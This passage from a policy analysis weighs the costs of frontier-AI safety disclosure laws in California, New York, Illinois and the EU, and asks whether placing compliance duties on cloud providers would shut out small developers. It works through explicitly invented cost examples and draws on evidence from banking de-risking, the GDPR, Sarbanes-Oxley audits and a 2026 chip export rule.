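Staffing is a constraint as well as money. If compliance occupies five people, that is a twentieth of Rowan's staff, and they may well be among the few who understand the model best.

Comparing compliance costs with revenue can exaggerate the burden, because a firm that trains at this scale has other large bills. When the rent of an H100 rose from $2 to $3 an hour, the cost of Rowan's training run went up by about $7 million. A company that can survive that increase can probably survive a $2 million compliance bill, although it would have to pay both.

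### Evidence costs and filing costs

A developer pays both to produce safety evidence and to file it. Production costs cover the tests, the specialists who run them, the safeguards and the records of who approved a release, while filing costs cover drafting, redacting, legal review and uploading the result to a state's portal. National Law Review's compliance checklist likewise separates a filing calendar from an evidence file that holds evaluations, mitigation records and support for public statements.

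Producing the evidence for a disclosure is likely to cost much more than filing it. Suppose a developer spends $5 million testing a new model and $50,000 filing the results with each of four authorities. If the authorities agreed to accept one filing, the developer would save $150,000, or about 3% of its $5.2 million total. These figures are invented, but filing would have to cost many times more for a single filing to save a large share of the total.

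The law adds only the evidence costs that a developer would not have taken on anyway. New York's legislature found that publishing frontier AI frameworks was already voluntary best practice among the major developers. For them, the law mostly adds filing costs and the risk of a penalty. Rowan may never have tested whether a model could help with weapons, so the EU's rules would require it to build or hire a testing team.

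Larch could also reduce its evidence costs by promising less in its Californian framework. Rowan can't do this because the EU requires it to evaluate the model, so the smaller company may have less control over its costs than the larger one.

Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have reduced evidence costs by not requiring a new protocol and report when a developer expected no material difference in capabilities or risks between a new model and one it had already evaluated. That would have saved a good deal on minor updates, but the developer would have decided which updates were minor.

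Governments can also pay for some of the testing. New York has launched a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the state review developers' frameworks. SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, if legislators fund it, and the California committee's analysis lists safety testing among the cluster's uses. A firm like Rowan would gain much more from free access to computers and evaluators than from a shorter form, but neither project seems to guarantee it that access yet.

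### Filing once

Larch's duplicate filing is most obvious in its reports on internal use. California, New York and Illinois each want a summary every three months, unless the developer arranges another schedule. That makes 12 filings a year about four sets of assessments. Reason Foundation complains that California requires these summaries even when nothing has changed, and worries that this will make the useful ones harder to find. Filing less often during quiet periods would help, but New York's office has to agree to it.

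#### Common templates

The state laws are similar enough that one set of documents could serve all three. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes California's and New York's required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, though the laws' wording differs slightly. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter in its framework, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Documents written to meet New York's wording can satisfy both laws.

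Incident forms are just as similar, since New York and Illinois require the same four items as California. Their registration requirements are also nearly the same, but New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year. The agencies could adopt a common form for most of this information without new legislation. The earlier Illinois text also required risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make them easier to reuse.

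#### Accepting another government's filing

All three states have a clause that lets developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule. In New York, a developer declares that it will follow the federal rule and sends the state a copy of each report when it sends the report to federal authorities. The developer does not have to prepare a second report, but breaking the federal rule also violates New York law, so the state can enforce it too.

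For Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, so a federal law on incident reporting alone would reduce duplication in California and New York but not in Illinois.

No federal statute yet gives these clauses much effect. Congress could remove most of the duplication by overriding the state duties, but the revision of the FRONTIER Act that Representative Trahan outlined on 19 November would leave more protective state laws in force. Larch would then have to make a federal filing in addition to its others, unless the states accepted the federal one in place of their own.

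None of these clauses accepts a European filing, but the other Illinois bill would have. That bill would have treated developers as compliant if they had a similar safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. A federal testing agreement or compliance with another state's similar framework would also have sufficed. However, the bill would have protected compliant developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. This would have been a large concession by Illinois, which might never have seen most of the documents held in Brussels.

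#### Sharing between states

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York pass confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. The platform suits New York because the state's AI office belongs to its Department of Financial Services. New York's law lets the office send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". Illinois has a narrower list of recipients for its incident reports: its own legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies.

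If New York shared its reports with other states, those without a disclosure law would get information at almost no cost to developers. Developers would save money only if the other states accepted New York's copy instead of demanding their own, and California and Illinois would probably have to change their laws to do that. States that haven't yet legislated might see access to New York's reports as a reason not to create another filing duty.

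Confidentiality is the main difficulty. New York exempts the reports it shares from its own public records law, but it can't exempt them from the receiving state's. If a journalist in another state could request Larch's internal-use summary, Larch would have a strong reason to write the next one as vaguely as possible. New York would need to check each state's rules, or get a binding promise of secrecy, before sharing any reports.

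## Do intermediary duties cut that cost or drive smaller developers out?

No government seems to have made cloud providers collect or check developers' safety disclosures, so there is no direct test of whether such a duty saves developers money or shuts them out. The nearest evidence comes from banking, data protection and company audits, and from a few weeks of reactions to the American export rule of November 2026.

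### How an intermediary could save money

If ten developers each work out how to count their training compute, prove who owns them and format a report, they duplicate work that a cloud provider could do with one system for all its customers. Once the provider has verified who owns Rowan, the firm of 100 people that trains a model with just over 10^25 FLOP, it can reuse that check for every later filing. It can also tell Rowan how many chip-hours each training run used, which would help Rowan calculate the compute figure that the European Union requires in a model's documentation.

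A few companies could do much of this work. Allison and Triolo reported in 2024 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the $180 billion global market for rented computing infrastructure. Companies of this size already employ people to screen customers. Under the new export rule, data centres abroad that want advanced American chips must also find out who owns their customers, so adding a question about safety filings would cost them less than building a new system.

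Online payments are an encouraging precedent because the payment company saves small shops money by taking over the risky part of the job. A shop that lets a payment company handle its customers' card numbers has a much shorter security questionnaire to fill in than one that stores the numbers itself. But a cloud provider that only looks up a filing takes over none of Rowan's safety testing. To save Rowan a comparable amount, it would have to offer the testing as a service, with the specialists and test questions that Rowan lacks.

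### How an intermediary could shut developers out

A provider that serves the wrong customer may have to pay a penalty, while one that turns away an honest customer loses only the profit on that account. As an invented example, suppose that a provider makes a 10% profit on what its customers spend, that checking a customer costs $5,000, and that each customer brings a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 million fine, which is an expected cost of $10,000. The provider would then expect to lose money on any customer that spends less than $150,000, so it would have a reason to turn smaller customers away.

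| Customer | Spending on chips | Profit before checks | Profit after the check | Profit after the check and the expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, which adapts an open model for law firms | $50,000 | $5,000 | Nothing | –$10,000 |
| A larger start-up | $1 million | $100,000 | $95,000 | $85,000 |
| Rowan | $21 million | $2.1 million | $2.095 million | $2.085 million |

The provider would be better off dropping Alder, even though Alder is far below every compute threshold. It could instead pass the costs on to Alder, but this would raise Alder's bill by 30%. Rowan is much less likely to be dropped, because it is such a large customer that turning it away would make financial sense only if the provider saw about a one-in-five chance of a fine.

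The duty could also drive out small cloud companies. A compliance system that costs $500,000 a year would take 2.5% of a small provider's $20 million revenue, but 0.005% of a large provider's $10 billion. If the small provider closes, its customers have fewer alternatives when a large one refuses them or raises its prices. According to Allison and Triolo, an earlier attempt to write customer-check rules for cloud companies stalled early in the Biden administration after the industry pushed back.

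### A model of the total cost

Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten developers must each make a disclosure. If they file directly, each spends $2 million, for a total of $20 million. If 30 cloud providers file instead, each provider spends $0.5 million on a system and $5,000 on each customer check.

With 2,000 checks: (30 × $0.5 million) + (2,000 × $5,000) = $25 million

With 200 checks: (30 × $0.5 million) + (200 × $5,000) = $16 million

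The two arrangements cost the same when providers make 1,000 checks. Only ten customers owe a disclosure under either arrangement, so nearly all the checks are on customers with nothing to disclose. Whether it is cheaper to use providers therefore depends on the screening threshold, which is the amount of computing power at which a provider has to check a customer.

This calculation assumes that the developers no longer spend anything, which is unrealistic because only they can test their models. With 200 checks, using providers saves $4 million, or $400,000 per developer. If each developer still has to spend more than that on evidence, the saving disappears.

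| Providers | Checks | Evidence each developer still pays for | Total cost | Compared with $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2,000 | Nothing | $25 million | $5 million more |
| 30 | 200 | Nothing | $16 million | $4 million less |
| 30 | 200 | $1.5 million | $31 million | $11 million more |
| 5 | 200 | Nothing | $3.5 million | $16.5 million less |
| 5 | 200 | $1.5 million | $18.5 million | $1.5 million less |

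The number of providers matters at least as much as the number of checks. A legislature could reasonably limit the duty to the few companies with clusters large enough for frontier training, which would also spare small cloud firms the fixed cost.

Even then, a provider can save developers at most the cost of filing. If filing makes up only 4% of each developer's $2 million cost, ten developers can save at most $800,000 in total. That would pay for one provider's system and 60 checks.

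A provider can save a developer money only if its report replaces one the developer would otherwise have to make. Under a duty to refuse, the developer still files with the regulator and the provider then checks that it has filed, which adds the provider's costs to the developer's.

### What banks did

Banks have had to check their customers for decades, and the penalties for mistakes can be large. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion over failures that included weak controls on money laundering. Banks make very little by comparison on a small money-transfer shop's account, so many have stopped serving such customers.

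For *Derisking along the Southwest Border Raises Concerns* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated that 80% had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. That figure is hard to interpret, since the rules are supposed to make banks drop some customers. More worryingly, a similar share, about 80%, limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because such customers attract closer attention from regulators. These banks were avoiding the burden of supervision, whether or not the customer had done anything wrong.

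In a 2015 World Bank survey, 28% of money-transfer companies and 45% of their agents said they could no longer get banking services. Companies that had lost an account may have been more likely to answer. *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) used payment records instead and found that the number of banks handling cross-border payments for other banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of the payments grew. Low profits may explain part of that fall. Neither source compares banks with similar ones that had no duty to check customers, so neither can show how much of the exclusion the rules caused.

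Banks and cloud providers would have a similar motive to refuse customers, because both would be liable for someone else's actions. But a money-transfer shop is about as valuable to a bank as Alder is to its cloud provider. The banking experience is therefore strong evidence against checks on every customer, but much weaker evidence against a duty that begins with customers who spend $20 million.

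### What happened after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It made websites more cautious about the outside vendors that supply tools such as advertising and visitor statistics, because a website can be liable for sharing its visitors' data with them.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites. Within a week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors. Both effects had faded overall by the end of 2018, but they lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators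 watched most closely.

This is fairly good evidence that companies drop small business partners when they become responsible for them. It is weaker evidence of how many customers a cloud provider would refuse, since a provider loses revenue when it drops a customer, while a website saves money when it drops a vendor. The study may be a better guide to how developers would choose a provider. Developers might move to Amazon or Microsoft if they worried that a small provider would mishandle their filings.

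*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The researchers also modelled the market and estimated that in the long run the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

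These losses are alarming, but they only loosely resemble the effects of a duty on compute providers. The GDPR puts its duties directly on app developers, including hobbyists as well as large companies. Many apps earn almost nothing, so even a small legal cost can be a reason to remove one. A developer that has just spent $21 million on training has much more to lose by giving up. The study is more relevant to a badly designed duty that reached companies like Alder.

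### What audits cost small listed companies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse, also made listed companies assess their internal controls and pay an auditor to examine the assessment (Section 404). American companies could delay compliance if their public float, the value of the shares held by outside investors, was under $75 million.

In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Iliev (2010) compared companies on either side of that limit. The companies that had to comply were otherwise similar to those that could wait, so the comparison comes close to an experiment. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees, adding about $700,000 for a typical company near the limit. Companies also reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended. But compliance reduced small companies' market value, so investors apparently thought the costs outweighed the benefits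 to them.

This is the best-designed of the studies, and the requirement it examines closely resembles the yearly audits that Illinois will require, in which an outside firm examines a company's procedures at the company's expense. The requirement is less like a duty on cloud providers, because they would not examine a developer's procedures. The study measures costs to shareholders, so it omits most of the benefit of an audit that prevents harm to other people. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the auditor's examination but still required them to assess their own controls.

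Exemptions can also discourage growth. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that companies below the $75 million limit had stayed small on purpose. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reported lower earnings than comparable companies.

### Early reactions to the export rule

The November rule is meant to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad, so their loss of access is weak evidence of unintended harm. Some firms have gone further than the rule requires, which is better evidence.

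Some chip sellers reportedly refuse to supply any neocloud (a specialist AI cloud company) that has Chinese customers. Stan (2026) notes in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that CNBC's report relies on two unnamed people. The rule itself lets a data centre rent up to about 758 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. A neocloud that rents 80 to a Chinese start-up uses about a tenth of that allowance but could still lose its supplier. If the report is right, these refusals are the clearest sign so far of de-risking in the market for computing power.

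Small cloud companies have other reasons to worry:

- **Missing answers.** A neocloud without compliance staff could lose its chips without having a single restricted customer, because failing to answer a seller's questions counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day.
- **Customers' customers.** Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) expects operators to need information about whom their customers serve, which existing contracts may not entitle them to.
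- **Legal work.** The rule is 132 pages long, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and a small company has to understand it as well as a large one does.
- **Customer lists.** Nvidia now asks neoclouds who their customers are and how much capacity each needs before it allocates any chips, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, which relays a report in The Information. Nvidia has not published the requirement and declined to comment.

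Investors reacted badly, and shares in two Malaysian data-centre builders, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell by nearly 20% on 17 November, according to Latiff and Kok's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump*. They quote Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint, who said the regulatory burden had "fundamentally shifted from hardware manufacturers to cloud service providers and enterprises". Shares in three of the better-known neoclouds, CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren, lost between 26% and 36% in a week, then rose 9% to 10% in early trading the next Monday, according to Stocktwits' *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Rally After Sell-Off*.

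The rule is only one possible cause of these falls. Neoclouds have borrowed heavily, and The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* had already discussed how many of them the market could support. The effects within Malaysia also vary. In The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), the property consultant Samuel Tan says investors in Johor have become more selective but haven't left. Some data centres there mostly host shopping and social media apps, and are less exposed to the rule.

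Developers elsewhere may even benefit for a while. Singh reports that sellers appear to be looking for new buyers for chips once meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Stan writes that the price of renting a B300, a newer Nvidia chip, has fallen about 7% in a month. A fall of that size would save Rowan about $1.5 million on a $21 million training run, far more than a customer check would cost it.

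If some neoclouds fail, an expert quoted in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expects other companies to buy their equipment and probably change the price. If the buyers were the largest cloud companies, small developers could be worse off because they would have fewer suppliers to choose from. SemiAnalysis (2025) thought the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule might cause a similar shift, moving chips towards large American cloud companies operating abroad, though it expected the biggest neoclouds to cope. The government never enforced the rule, so this prediction wasn't tested.

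None of these reports names a neocloud that has closed because of the November rule, or a small developer outside the restricted countries that has lost its chips. But the rule was only about two weeks old in early December, and its deadline for existing arrangements is not until February.

### Protecting small developers

A high screening threshold is the simplest remedy and, in the model, the most effective one. If providers had to check only customers that spend more than $5 million a year on chips, Alder and the start-up that spends $1 million would never need a check. A check would cost about 0.02% of Rowan's training bill. Some developers would stay just under the threshold, as small listed companies did, or split their work between providers. The chip sellers' refusal to supply neoclouds that have any Chinese customers also suggests that nervous firms may apply stricter limits than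 the law requires.

A safe harbour, which protects a firm from liability if it takes specified steps, could make providers less nervous. The law could exempt providers from liability for any customer below the threshold. For customers above it, a provider would be protected if it had found the customer's filing in the regulator's register and kept a record. This would remove the expected fine of $10,000 per customer from the earlier example, though not the cost of the check. Cloud providers can't tell whether a safety filing is true, so the usual objection to safe harbours, that protected firms stop looking for problems, matters less here.

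Official lists work similarly. After the United States blacklisted the cloud company Megaspeed and six related entities on 24 November, Malaysia's trade ministry had data-centre operators warned not to serve them, according to The Straits Times. An operator needs only a minute to check a customer's name against those seven entries. Tracing every customer's owners takes much longer, and a cautious operator may turn away customers whose owners it can't trace.

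Small developers could also have a right to know why a provider refused them and to appeal. The EU's second Payment Services Directive gives payment companies a comparable right. Banks must offer them accounts on objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate terms, and must explain any refusal to the regulator. For cloud customers, this right would have several weaknesses:

- A provider that has reported a suspicion about a customer may not be free to reveal it, much as banks generally can't tell customers about their reports on them.
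- A provider can always say that it has no chips to spare, which will often be true while demand exceeds supply.
- Rowan needs 20,000 H100s for only about two weeks, so an appeal that takes a month would come too late unless the provider had to hold the booking in the meantime.

An appeal to the regulator would work best if the provider could refuse a customer on safety grounds only when the register showed no valid filing. The regulator could then settle most disputes by correcting the register.

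Public computing resources would help developers that no private provider wants to serve, but they are an expensive way to support training. At $3 an hour per chip, a $100 million public fund would pay for fewer than five training runs like Rowan's. Safety testing needs far less computing power. If one round of tests took 1,000 H100s for a week, it would cost about $500,000, and the same fund could pay for almost 200 rounds. Funding tests would reduce the cost of producing evidence, which a duty on cloud providers does not do, although Rowan would still need to find specialists to run them.
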